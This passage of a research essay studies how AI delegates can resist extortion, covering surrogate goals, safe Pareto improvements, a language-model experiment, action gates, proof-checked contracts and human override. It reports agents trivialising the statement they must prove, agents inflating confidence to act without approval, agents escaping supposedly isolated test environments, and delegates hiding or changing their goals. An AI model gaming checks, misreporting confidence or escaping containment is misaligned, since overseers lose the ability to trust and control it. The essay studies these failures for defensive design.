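1. The principal chooses an outcome that does it no harm but costs the threatener as much as the attack would. Here the threatener would burn 20 of its own money.
2. The principal makes its delegate care about preventing this exactly as much as it cares about preventing the attack. If the delegate would concede to 60% of threats against the website, it now also concedes to 60% of threats to burn money.
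3. The principal shows threateners that it has done so.
4. The threatener demands 100 and says that it will burn 20 if the delegate refuses. This is the substitute threat.
5. The delegate pays, or it refuses and the threatener burns the money. The website stays up either way.

The threatener earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 on average, the same as from a threat against the website. The principal's average loss falls from 180 to 60 because it no longer has a 40% chance of losing 300. The threatener still gets paid as often as before, so a surrogate goal does not discourage extortion.

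| Policy | Does the threatener believe in it? | What happens | Principal's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede 60% of the time | – | real threat | −180 |
| Refuse outright | yes | no threat | 0 |
| Refuse outright | no | real threat, refusal, attack | −300 |
| Surrogate goal | yes | substitute threat | −60 |
| Surrogate goal | no | real threat | −180 |

A surrogate goal that nobody believes in leaves the principal no worse off than before, as Baumann noted, whereas an unseen refusal policy can leave the principal worse off. If threateners are equally likely to believe either policy, outright refusal does better only when the probability of belief is above two thirds. This threshold doesn't depend on how often the delegate concedes, but it rises with the harm at stake. If the attack would cost the principal 3,000 instead of 300, refusal would do better only if it convinced more than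 about 97% of threateners. Surrogate goals are therefore most attractive where a single executed threat would be a disaster.

The two policies can also be combined. A delegate that refuses both real and substitute threats would deter anyone who believed it would refuse. Someone who doubted this but accepted that the delegate treats both kinds of threat the same could make a substitute threat, and would lose 20 without hurting the principal. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any tougher measure, so that threateners who want to punish that measure will also aim at the substitute.

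### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and it is "safe" if it doesn't depend on predicting how the players' representatives will act. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) examines whether players who hand a game to representatives can achieve such an improvement by changing their instructions. The surrogate goal in the example qualifies however often the delegate concedes, as long as the threatener switches to the substitute, because the threatener gets what it would have got anyway and the principal avoids the attack whenever the delegate refuses.

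The argument rests on the assumptions that the representatives never choose an option when another is better no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in a version of Chicken. Each player dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, but never would, because conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing.

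The players agree beforehand that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and that the two slips will determine what they actually do. If one writes "dare" and the other "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over part of the 8, so that whoever wrote "dare" ends up with 5 and the other with 3. If both write "swerve", they split the 8 equally. If both write "dare", they draw lots between a real collision and both swerving, with odds that give each of them −2 on average.

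Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5. The players therefore have the same reasons as before to be bold or cautious, but no result is worse for either player and most are better. They don't have to agree on who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common than earlier methods did.

Slips of paper are easier to verify than altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) observe in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that proving a representative acts on altered goals seems to require a clear view of how it makes decisions. Anyone can check afterwards whether the players did what the slips required, so a court could enforce the agreement, or the players could stake their reputations on it. But both sides have to sign up in advance. Two companies in a long-running dispute might do that, but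 an anonymous extortionist almost certainly wouldn't. Against strangers, a principal needs something it can adopt alone, such as a surrogate goal.

### Why redirection needs finer proof

With a refusal policy, the principal only has to convince the threatener that the chance of refusal is above the deterrence threshold, which is five in six in the running example. With a surrogate goal, the principal has to convince the threatener that, for any demand, the delegate is as likely to concede to a substitute threat as to an equally credible threat against what the principal really values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements calls this property concession equivalence.

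A small difference in how often the delegate concedes to each kind of threat can change which one the threatener makes. Suppose the threatener thinks the delegate concedes to 60% of real threats but only 57% of substitute ones. A substitute threat then earns the threatener 48.4 on average instead of 52, so it threatens the website. The threatener has good reason to suspect such a gap, because the principal loses nothing when the delegate refuses a substitute threat.

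The principal can make up for some doubt by choosing a substitute threat that costs less to carry out. If the threatener would have to burn only 10, the substitute would be at least as profitable as the original threat as long as the delegate conceded to about 56.4% of such threats. The agenda lets the costs of the two threats differ by a chosen ratio. Even a substitute that cost nothing to carry out would make up for a shortfall of only 8 percentage points in the concession rate.

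The principal could instead make the delegate slightly less willing to concede to real threats, which the language-model researchers mention but did not test. If the delegate conceded to 50% of real threats and 60% of substitute ones, the threatener would clearly prefer the substitute. But a threatener unaware of the surrogate goal would still attack the website, and the principal would lose 200 on average instead of 180.

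A threatener would need far more trials to verify redirection than to verify outright refusal. If it watched 17 realistic trials and the delegate refused every time, it could rule out a refusal rate below five in six with 95% confidence. For redirection, measuring the gap between two concession rates near 60% to within 2 percentage points would take about 4,600 trials of each kind of threat. The threatener would also have to trust that the delegate behaves the same way outside the trials. In a real negotiation, it would see the response to only one kind of threat, so it could never check afterwards that the delegate would have treated the other equally.

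### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals* (April 2026), Oesterheld and four colleagues tested whether they could make language models treat the two kinds of threat alike. They drafted 101 scenarios with GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to the company. The substitute threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

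The researchers compared four methods:

- Simple prompting explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, so that it answers substitute threats as it used to answer real ones.
- The three-step method uses separate prompts. One asks whether the text contains a substitute threat, another rewrites any such threat as the corresponding real one, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten text.
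- A variant of the three-step method fine-tunes the model that does the rewriting.

The main measure compares how often the altered model gave in to the substitute threat with how often the original model gave in to the real one. The researchers took 20 responses per scenario, squared the difference between the two frequencies, corrected for sampling error and averaged over the scenarios. They equate a score of 0.001 with a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

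They also tested whether the surrogate goal would affect decisions unrelated to threats. A delegate whose surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned might, for instance, campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The test used another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some used "threaten" to mean "endanger", as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash.

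| Method | Match between responses to substitute and real threats | Approximate change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | much worse than the other methods | a bit over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | best | 9% |
| Three steps | close second | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The ranking on the main measure was the same for all the models tested. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. If the detection step finds no substitute threat, the model receives the original text and responds as usual. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

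The three-step method's equal treatment of substitute and real threats may also be easier to prove to a threatener. The model that decides whether to concede is not told that the threat was a substitute, so the design guarantees equal treatment if detection and rewriting work perfectly. The threatener could inspect those two steps instead of counting thousands of concessions, but it would still need to know that the principal was really running this program.

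The evidence is limited, partly because the models are old. The researchers did their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more faithfully, or may refuse threats so consistently that there is little left to match. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and many gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to concede to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary delegate would yield.

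The main measure also ignores the direction of any mismatch. A delegate that concedes to substitute threats 3 points too often gets the same score as one that concedes 3 points too rarely, although only the second gives threateners a reason to go back to threatening the website. Most importantly, the study measured only how the models behaved. Nobody played a threatener who had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so it is unknown whether a threatener would make the substitute threat.

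### Hidden costs and unconvincing goals

In the experiment, each scenario stated what the threat would cost to carry out, but real principals have to guess. Baumann argued in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener may know something about its own costs that makes the original target more attractive. Suppose it already controls the computers it would use, so attacking the website would cost it 5 instead of 20. Threatening the website then earns it 58 on average, while threatening to burn 20 still earns it 52.

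His answer is to make the substitute more attractive, though he accepts that this has a drawback. If the principal lowers the amount to be burned to 5, this threatener no longer prefers the website. But threateners who would have earned 52 from a real threat now earn 58 from the substitute, and some people who found extortion not quite worth the trouble will take it up. Baumann (2019) set out to model the problem mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information*, with costs that only the threatener knows, such as damage to its reputation.

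A threatener might also combine the two by threatening to burn money and take down the website. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that the delegate cares more as more money is burned. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to burn more money instead of also threatening the website.

Baumann's other main objection is that others may not believe the delegate has the surrogate goal. People usually work out what an agent cares about by watching what it does. But a good surrogate goal should hardly ever affect what the delegate does, since the principal doesn't want it to waste effort on preventing harmless events. The better a delegate does on something like the 1,216 scenarios, the less its everyday behavior will suggest that it minds seeing money burned. The principal could let it spend a little on the surrogate goal so that others can see it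 has one. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, but nobody can yet build such systems from language models.

A delegate that really cares about its surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because others may threaten the goal if they know about it. The delegate may also want to drop the goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the surrogate goal before the delegate adopts it, and then preventing the delegate from changing its goals again.

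### Joining must not raise anyone's demands

The most serious objection is that knowing about the scheme changes how people bargain. Once threats are harmless, the principal would rather refuse them all. If it quietly cut the delegate's concession rate from 60% to 20%, a substitute threat would earn the threatener 4 on average instead of 52. A threatener that expects this has no reason to accept the substitute and may go back to threatening the website.

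This problem can arise even if the principal doesn't intend to cheat. A company that regularly replaces its delegates and keeps those with the best results will gradually end up with tougher ones, because refusals no longer harm it. The agenda compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

It describes two conditions that a counterparty might insist on before joining:

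- Participation independence means that an agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the counterparty had not joined.
- Foreknowledge independence means that they are the same as if the agent had known, before settling its demands, that the counterparty would not join.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins the scheme, but have chosen that figure only because it expected the scheme to soften any conflict. If it had known that the other side would stay out, it would have asked for 50%. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary. It is much harder to prove than the first, because the influence may lie in a training decision that someone made years earlier. Oesterheld, whom the agenda quotes, agrees that it would be a problem if a principal made many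 such decisions differently because it planned to use surrogate goals later.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each side would want to join. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

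Each assistant can instead run what the paper calls a renegotiation program, which starts from the demand the assistant would have made anyway. The program keeps that demand if the other assistant doesn't run such a program. If both run one and their demands clash, each proposes a fallback, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Here they could both propose slot 3. Neither principal does worse with slot 3 than if it had given in completely, so neither gets a better deal by provoking a clash.

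The proof assumes that the assistants can read each other's programs exactly, and that nobody treats a program more harshly for being willing to renegotiate. Anthony DiGiovanni's group questions both assumptions in the agenda it published two years later. Some agents may respond only to crude facts about a counterparty, such as whether it uses these schemes at all, and bargain harder with those that do. The group also reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs repair because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The proof has both sides commit at the same time, whereas a principal that publishes a policy commits before the threatener does.

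A principal that rushes to lock in outright refusal may also lose the chance to redirect threats later. As part of the agenda, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk plan to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering such alternatives. So far they have found that models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, though they call this evidence anecdotal. An ordinary safety rule could also prevent redirection, for example if it forbade an AI system ever to change its goals without human approval and no human could be reached.

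The order of decisions matters too. If the principal decides how tough the delegate should be before adding the surrogate goal, it may choose a reckless policy, because it will never suffer from the substitute threats. If it adds the goal first and leaves the bargaining to the delegate, the delegate has no reason to be reckless, because it really wants to prevent those threats from being carried out. A threatener might then need to verify only the change of goal, though the agenda treats this as an open question. This approach would also require the principal to give up control over how its delegate bargains, with no way to take it back once the threats arrive.

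## Bind the delegate and the principal

A refusal policy can fail in two ways once a threat arrives. The delegate may give in because it misreads the policy or because the threatener persuades it, or the principal may give in and change the delegate's orders.

### Three places to put the refusal

A principal can have the refusal trained into the model, write it into the delegate's instructions, or put it in an action gate, a separate program between the delegate and its tools that blocks any action the agreed rules do not allow.

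Training changes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so a trained refusal may survive a careless change of instructions. But as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, training can only make an agent more likely to respect an agreement. An outsider can't confirm the refusal by inspecting the numbers, and many principals rent their models from a developer and have little say in the training.

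Instructions are easier to inspect, since the principal can publish them. But the model still has to interpret them while arguing with the threatener, and the principal can rewrite them in seconds.

Suppose instead that the company in the running example keeps its bank credentials in an action gate. The delegate can request payments, but the gate pays only accounts on a fixed list, and only what the company owed them before the conversation began. The gate doesn't have to detect the threat to block the payment, so a threatener could persuade the delegate completely and still not get its 100.

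This makes the gate the easiest of the three for an outsider to verify. The outsider can predict the gate by checking a short set of rules and confirming that no payment can bypass them, which security engineers call complete mediation. Predicting a model would require considering every message that anyone might send it. The outsider also needs evidence that the program they read is the one running, but they would need that for a model or a set of instructions too.

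The drawback is that the delegate can't pay a new supplier until someone adds that supplier to the list. The delegate also needs instructions to refuse. If it promises a payment that the gate then blocks, the threatener has been misled about the policy and may attack, which would cost the company 300.

*An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) proposes a common format for connecting such checks to agents. A program about to act for an agent sends a bundle of evidence to a separate verifier, which returns "allow" or "deny". The proposal is one person's submission, not an adopted standard, and it covers only the exchange of messages, so the parties would still have to agree on what the evidence must prove.

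### Concessions a gate cannot block

A gate controls only what passes through it, and a delegate can give things up in other ways.

| Concession | What a gate can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hold the credentials and check each payment | Payments from other accounts |
| Documents | Limit which files go to which recipients | Contents the delegate has read and can describe |
| Words, such as an apology or a promise | Limit recipients, or have another model read each message | Disguised meanings |
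| Delay, such as a late complaint | File the complaint automatically at the deadline | Deadlines nobody foresaw |
| Inaction, such as not bidding for a contract | Submit a bid prepared in advance | Most other cases |

Verbal concessions are hard to prevent because the delegate has to be able to talk. The principal can at least keep secrets from it. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, an agent can have a passport sent to a consulate without seeing the passport's contents, so it can't leak them. They also discuss *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which proves that a monitored agent stays within limits on its effects, budgets and disclosures. The proof doesn't cover what a permitted message means, and the paper relies on less certain methods against attacks hidden in the wording.

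Giving in through inaction is even harder to prevent, because there is no action to block. If a threatener tells the company to withdraw from a tender, the delegate can comply by doing nothing. A gate that acts by itself can cover a few predictable cases. In other cases, a threatener who wants silence or delay learns very little from inspecting a gate and has to judge how the delegate is likely to behave.

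### How Proof-Carrying Contracts work

A simple gate compares each request with a list of permitted actions. The system that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026 instead lets the agent take any action, provided it first proves that the action will not break the agreed rules.

Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The arrangement works as follows:

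1. The parties write a contract in a formal language. Its clauses state what must be true at every moment: the agent has committed no more than 2,000 euros, has sent the passport only to the consulate, and has booked only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The contract also defines the goal and lists the tools the agent may use.
2. Both parties check the software of the Airlock, the isolated system in which the agent will run. They do this by remote attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about what it is running. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and of 300 euros in escrow, which is money held back until an agreed condition is met.
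3. The agent requests a tool call, such as a hotel booking, and attaches a proof that the call will keep every clause true.
4. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove, and a small program checks the proof.
5. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the booking. If not, nothing happens, and the agent learns why and can try something else.
6. Between calls, a control routine watches for changes and closes the contract if waiting any longer might break a clause.
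7. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

The statement in step 4 has a precise form. Let C(s) mean that every clause holds in state s. Each tool comes with a model, which is a description of every state the call could lead to, including states halfway through. The agent must prove that, for every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see,

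- the model allows at least one result of the call, and
- every result s′ that the model allows satisfies C(s′).

The first condition prevents the trick of using a model that allows no results at all, which would make "every result satisfies C" true but meaningless. The agent also has to allow for changes that might happen while the Airlock is checking the proof.

Proving that a booking stays within budget takes simple arithmetic. If the agent has a budget of 2,000 euros, has committed 900 and wants a room for 500, it has to show that 900 + 500 is at most 2,000. A conventional gate might instead cap each of the three nights at 600 euros. That also protects the budget, but it forbids paying 900 for the first night and 500 for each of the others, which totals only 1,900. Other clauses may require long and difficult proofs, but checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one.

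In an illustrated session, the agency earns a commission from a particular hotel, so its agent tries to book a room there. The Airlock rejects the call because nobody has rated the hotel. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets the same recorded 5 both times. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to a false address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock does this without detecting the conflict of interest or the fraud. A threat also works by changing what the delegate wants to do, so a check that doesn't depend on the delegate's motives is useful here too.

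The agent must not be allowed to write the statement it proves. Ciliberto and colleagues mention that agents in another system changed the notation so that they were proving something trivial.

### A clause against paying under threat

Nothing in the travel contract concerns threats, but a similar contract could contain much of a refusal policy. A clause for the company in the running example might read:

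> For every payment in the ledger, either (1) the company already owed the payee that amount under a contract registered before the current conversation, or (2) the expert has read all correspondence with the payee and recorded "no threat".

Part 1 needs only a look-up, but Part 2 needs judgement, which a formula can't supply. It therefore relies on what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, a procedure that the parties fix when they sign, such as a particular model with a particular prompt. The contract treats the expert's verdict as the truth. Here the prompt could contain the previous section's draft definition of a threat and its worked examples.

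Suppose the threatener demands 100 and convinces the delegate that paying is wise. The delegate requests the payment. The company has no earlier debt to this payee, so the delegate must ask the expert, which reads the messages and records "threat". Asking again produces the same answer. The statement the delegate has to prove is now false, so no valid proof exists and the payment does not go through.

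The expert judges only the evidence it receives, so a threatener could make its threat by phone and then have an apparently unrelated firm send an invoice for "security advice". Removing part 2 would close this gap, but then the delegate couldn't buy anything new. A compromise is to limit the total that the delegate can pay new payees under part 2. If the limit is 5, a threatener can gain at most 5 from a disguised threat, and the deterrence threshold falls from 0.83 to 5/25, or 0.20.

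A threatener that knows the expert's model and prompt can also test messages in private until one passes. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specifying what evidence the experts see, and limiting repeated requests. They accept that no proof about the contract can show the expert's judgement is good.

The delegate should not act as its own expert. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that report their confidence and may act only if the reported figure is high enough. It proves that an agent rewarded both for accurate reports and for acting without human approval will exaggerate when its confidence is just below the bar. For example, suppose the agent loses the square of any error in its report and gains 0.1 if it gets to act. With a bar of 90%, an agent that is 60% sure does best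 to claim 90%, because it loses only 0.09 by exaggerating. A delegate rewarded for closing deals would have a similar reason to report that a demand was not a threat. One remedy the paper identifies is to separate the reporting role from the acting role.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. They checked the core results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. The guarantee rests on seven assumptions:

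| Assumption | How it could fail for the company |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The tool models cover everything a call can do | The bank adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| The contract starts with its clauses satisfied, and the control routine keeps them so | The ledger already contains a forbidden payment |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone swaps the payee after the check |
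| The records match the world | A payment leaves the bank without appearing in the ledger |
| The clauses express what the parties want | A concession passes as an ordinary purchase |
| The agent has no other way to act | The delegate finds a second route to the bank |

These assumptions are about software, access rights and the bank, not the delegate's character, so a threatener no longer has to ask how a language model would respond to pressure. Engineers and auditors have long experience of checking such things. Whether some of the assumptions hold depends on small details. For instance, the Airlock must write each payment into its ledger before sending it, because the bank may charge the account before any confirmation comes back.

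I think the last two assumptions are the weakest. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments that their developers believed were isolated, so a threatener has good reason to want separate evidence of isolation. And no computer can check whether a clause captures everything that people mean by a concession. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* makes a similar distinction. Lean checks the theorems, but anyone who applies them to a real system has to trust the definitions and a list of outside assumptions.

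It is also not known how well the Airlock works in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring whether agents find proofs in time, what resources this takes and how much useful work they complete, but they leave the evaluation for later. Under a refusal policy, an agent that can't find its proofs is at least safe, since it makes no payments, but this also leaves the company's suppliers unpaid.

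### Smart contracts, escrow and the Lean-Verified Handshake

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, that moves digital money according to fixed rules. If the company kept its funds in a contract that could pay only existing suppliers, a threatener could read the code and the balance without having to trust secure hardware. But the contract governs only what happens on the blockchain, whereas the Airlock can also control emails, documents and bookings. The contract also can't detect that the company is under threat unless someone enters that information. Many smart contracts include a key that lets their owner change the rules.

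Ordinary escrow can also put money beyond the delegate's reach, but the escrow holder can be persuaded to release it. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews devices of this kind, notes that mediators may act in their own interest, that legal contracts are incomplete and expensive to enforce, and that people can change code after others have inspected it.

*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) addresses a different problem, the Stag Hunt, in which two agents do best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone is worse than playing safe, so each may hold back out of doubt about the other. Ondras describes a wrapper through which all the agents make binding declarations of their moves, and proves in Lean that declaring cooperation is then never worse than declaring defection, and is sometimes better. The proof assumes a trustworthy source of information about what the agents have declared,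 and Ondras only sketches how secure hardware might provide one.

The Handshake wouldn't stop an extortionist. It helps agents that want the same outcome and are willing to use the wrapper, whereas a threatener gains only when the target gives in. It could help potential victims if each were willing to refuse as long as the others did.

An extortionist with its own Airlock might also prove that its attack will start automatically unless the target pays. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make threats more credible and suggest that some contracts should require extra approval or disclosure.

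### When the threatener calls the principal

An Airlock isolates the delegate but not the principal, so the principal has to bind itself as well. If the threatener calls a director instead, the director may pay from another account or replace the delegate with one that has no gate.

It could try to do so with a penalty, but a modest payment can undo it, as with the house buyer's bet. Suppose the company promises an outside firm 250 if it ever pays a threatener. Conceding would then cost 350, more than the 300 it would lose in the attack, so the company should refuse. But once the demand arrives, the firm expects to receive nothing, because the company is about to refuse. The firm therefore gains if the company offers it 50 to cancel the promise, and the company loses 150 instead of 300. Any fee below 200 benefits both. A threatener that foresees this will make the demand anyway. Raising the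 penalty to a million would not help, because the firm would still receive nothing if the company refused.

*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) explains why this happens in general. A contract with a delegate changes what outsiders do only if it would make the delegate act against the principal's interest in some situation that the parties expect to avoid. If that situation arises, the principal and delegate can both gain by rewriting the contract. When they can rewrite it freely at any time, the principal achieves nothing that it couldn't have achieved without a delegate, even if everyone saw the original contract.

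### Obstacles that preserve some commitment

A commitment can survive if something hinders renegotiation. For example, the principal may not know what the outsider did.

Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate this with an ultimatum game in which a proposer offers the principal's delegate either 1 or 2, and both sides get nothing if the delegate rejects the offer. The principal sees only whether the delegate accepted. Their contract makes the delegate pay the principal 2 if it accepts and 0.5 if it rejects. If the offer is 1, the delegate would lose 1 by accepting and 0.5 by rejecting, so it rejects. If the offer is 2, it would break even by accepting and lose 0.5 by rejecting, so it accepts. The proposer therefore offers 2.

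Suppose the proposer offers 1 anyway. The delegate could ask the principal to let it accept and hand over 0.75, which would be better for both of them than a rejection. But a delegate that had been offered 2 could make the same request and keep 1.25 for itself. The principal can't tell which offer the delegate received, so it has reason to say no.

An AI delegate might similarly report that the company faces a serious threat and ask for permission to pay. If the principal can't tell a real threat from a trick played on the delegate, it may sensibly ignore all such requests. But the threatener can contact the principal directly and demonstrate what it can do. And in another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's games, the principal has reason to agree even without knowing what the outsider did, because the delegate can offer a fixed sum that leaves the principal better off in every case.

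Private information about how much a refusal would hurt is another obstacle to renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1988 model by Dewatripont in which a company signs a visible contract with its union to deter a rival from entering its market. The contract can still deter the rival even though the company and the union could later renegotiate it, because by then the company has learned something that the union doesn't know.

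In the running example, nine in ten companies would lose 300 from an attack, and one in ten would lose 3,000. Only the company knows which kind it is. Each company has promised to pay an outside firm 200 if it ever pays a threatener.

- An ordinary company saves 200 by paying the threatener 100 instead of losing 300. The penalty cancels that gain, so the company has no reason to pay.
- A vulnerable company pays the threatener and the penalty, because 300 is far less than 3,000.
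- The threatener faces a 90% chance of refusal, which is above the threshold of 83%, so it makes no demand.

If an ordinary company asks to be released for less than 200, the outside firm may suspect that it is a vulnerable company, which would pay the full 200. So the firm refuses. The ordinary company can't offer more than 200, since that is all it stands to gain.

Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, found the same pattern in a market-entry game. An established company's promise to fight a rival in every case does not survive renegotiation. A promise to fight only when its costs are low does survive, and it keeps the rival out if the probability of low costs is above two thirds. They conclude that a credible commitment must allow some exceptions for the worst cases.

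This is awkward for a flat rule against paying, and it gives less protection than it first appears to. The outside firm has to assume the worst about anyone who asks for release. If it relied on the odds, it would expect to collect only 20 under the original promise, so it would accept 150 to cancel that promise. A threatener can also choose its target and the size of its threat, so it will look for companies that are allowed to give in.

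A commitment is also harder to renegotiate away if the two sides of the contract can't pay each other. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite a 1993 study by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo showing that, in some games, the commitment then survives even though the parties can renegotiate it. An action gate is partly similar because nobody can bribe a program. But people can bribe or persuade whoever can change the program, so it matters a great deal who that is.

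Removing the power to pay also has an advantage over penalising payment, because a threatener doesn't have to guess how badly the principal wants to pay if nobody can open the gate. Li's model of lending offers a parallel. A borrower who breaks her promise voids the contract, and the law determines what she loses, whatever she had promised. Her private temptation to default matters only because she is able to default. If every borrower were unable to break her promise, lenders would treat them all alike.

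### The law on revoking authority

The law of agency does little to hold a principal to its policy. Under English and American law, a principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, although it may then owe the agent compensation. An AI delegate couldn't claim this compensation because, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, the law does not generally recognise AI agents as legal persons. So the principal would have to make its promise to some other person or company.

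An exception applies to authority that protects the interest of the person who holds it. For instance, a borrower who authorises a lender to sell pledged goods if the loan goes unpaid can't normally withdraw that authority while the debt lasts. A company might use this exception by giving a lender a genuine claim on its cash and a right to veto unusual payments. The lender would have its own reason to block a concession, since money paid to an extortionist can't repay the loan. But the lender could waive the veto, and probably would if the threatened attack were likely to bankrupt the company.

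Under another rule, a principal may have to honour a promise its agent made if the other party reasonably believed the agent had authority to make it. The company makes that belief hard to defend by publishing the limits of its gate, so a threatener has less reason to value a promise extracted from the delegate.

### The conflict with human oversight

A refusal that nobody can reverse conflicts with the principle that people should be able to overrule AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can disregard, override or reverse its output and stop it. An agent that only pays bills would not usually count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit could.

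AI developers also want their models to accept correction. Anthropic, for example, asks its Claude models in their constitution not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct them. A model trained this way should stop refusing if its legitimate principal tells it to. This is a strong reason to put the irreversible part of a refusal policy in a gate. The model can then remain open to correction, while the principal has no quick way to pay.

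The gate can still do harm. If a threatener endangers people's lives, most people would want someone to be able to give in. But an exception for threats to life would encourage threateners to make those threats. I think it is better to use irreversible refusal only for delegates whose refusals would cause losses the principal can bear, and never in hospitals or power stations.

### Delays, key holders and one-way overrides

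Most safety interventions involve stopping an AI system, whereas giving in to a threat usually involves releasing something. A principal can therefore keep the power to stop its delegate at once while giving up the power to make a quick concession:

| What the principal does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Stops the delegate | At once |
| Removes a payee or lowers a limit | At once |
| Adds a payee or raises a limit | After 30 days |
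| Takes its money out of the gate | After 30 days |
| Changes the gate's program | After 30 days, with public notice |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. In the travel contract, ending the arrangement returns the escrow to the client. If stopping the delegate returned the company's money too, a director could stop it, collect the money and pay the threatener within the hour. Stopping the delegate must therefore leave the money frozen. For a high-risk system, this arrangement might still fall short of Article 14, because the person in charge could halt the delegate immediately but would have to wait a month to reverse its refusal.

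A delay makes it impossible to meet a 48-hour deadline. The threatener can set a longer one, but the threat must then remain viable until that deadline. Suppose the threatener spends 10 on making the demand, and the company has a 5% chance each day of fixing the weakness that makes the attack possible. The threat has about a 21% chance of lasting 30 days, and the deterrence threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.45. If making the demand costs nothing, the delay doesn't change the threshold, because it reduces the expected prize and the expected cost of attacking in the same proportion.

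The company could also require several people to approve any early release. Adding more of its own directors would help little, since they all want to avoid the same loss of 300. It would be better to use outside firms that have something to lose. Suppose three firms must all sign, and each would lose 100 in future business if people learned it had approved a concession. The company would have to pay them at least 300 in total, which is more than it could gain by meeting any demand. The same three firms would not be enough if the attack would cost the company 3,000.

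No arrangement is likely to cover everything the principal owns, but partial coverage reduces what a threatener can win. If the company can reach only 20 without waiting, and can't quickly borrow more, then a threatener can extract at most 20 with an urgent threat. The threshold falls to 20/40, so the threatener won't make the threat if it thinks the company is more likely than not to refuse.

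## Show which system is running

A company could publish the code of a strict action gate but run a lax one, so a counterparty needs evidence that the delegate's messages come from the system the company described.

### What has to be identified

A delegate's response to a threat depends on at least six things. If the company's evidence leaves one of them out, the company can change the policy by changing that one.

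| Part | What the company could do if nobody checks it |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produces | Put a more pliable model behind the same address |
| Instructions | Add "pay if refusing would cost us more" |
| Surrounding code | Rerun the model until it agrees to pay |
| Tools | Add a second payment tool that avoids the gate |
| Memory | Insert a note that a director has approved the payment |
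| Update rights | Leave everything as described until a threat arrives, then change it |

The rerunning trick works even if the model and its instructions are exactly as published. Suppose the delegate refuses in 95% of runs. Code that runs it 20 times and searches for a reply agreeing to pay will find at least one 64% of the time, and that reply will be the published model's genuine output.

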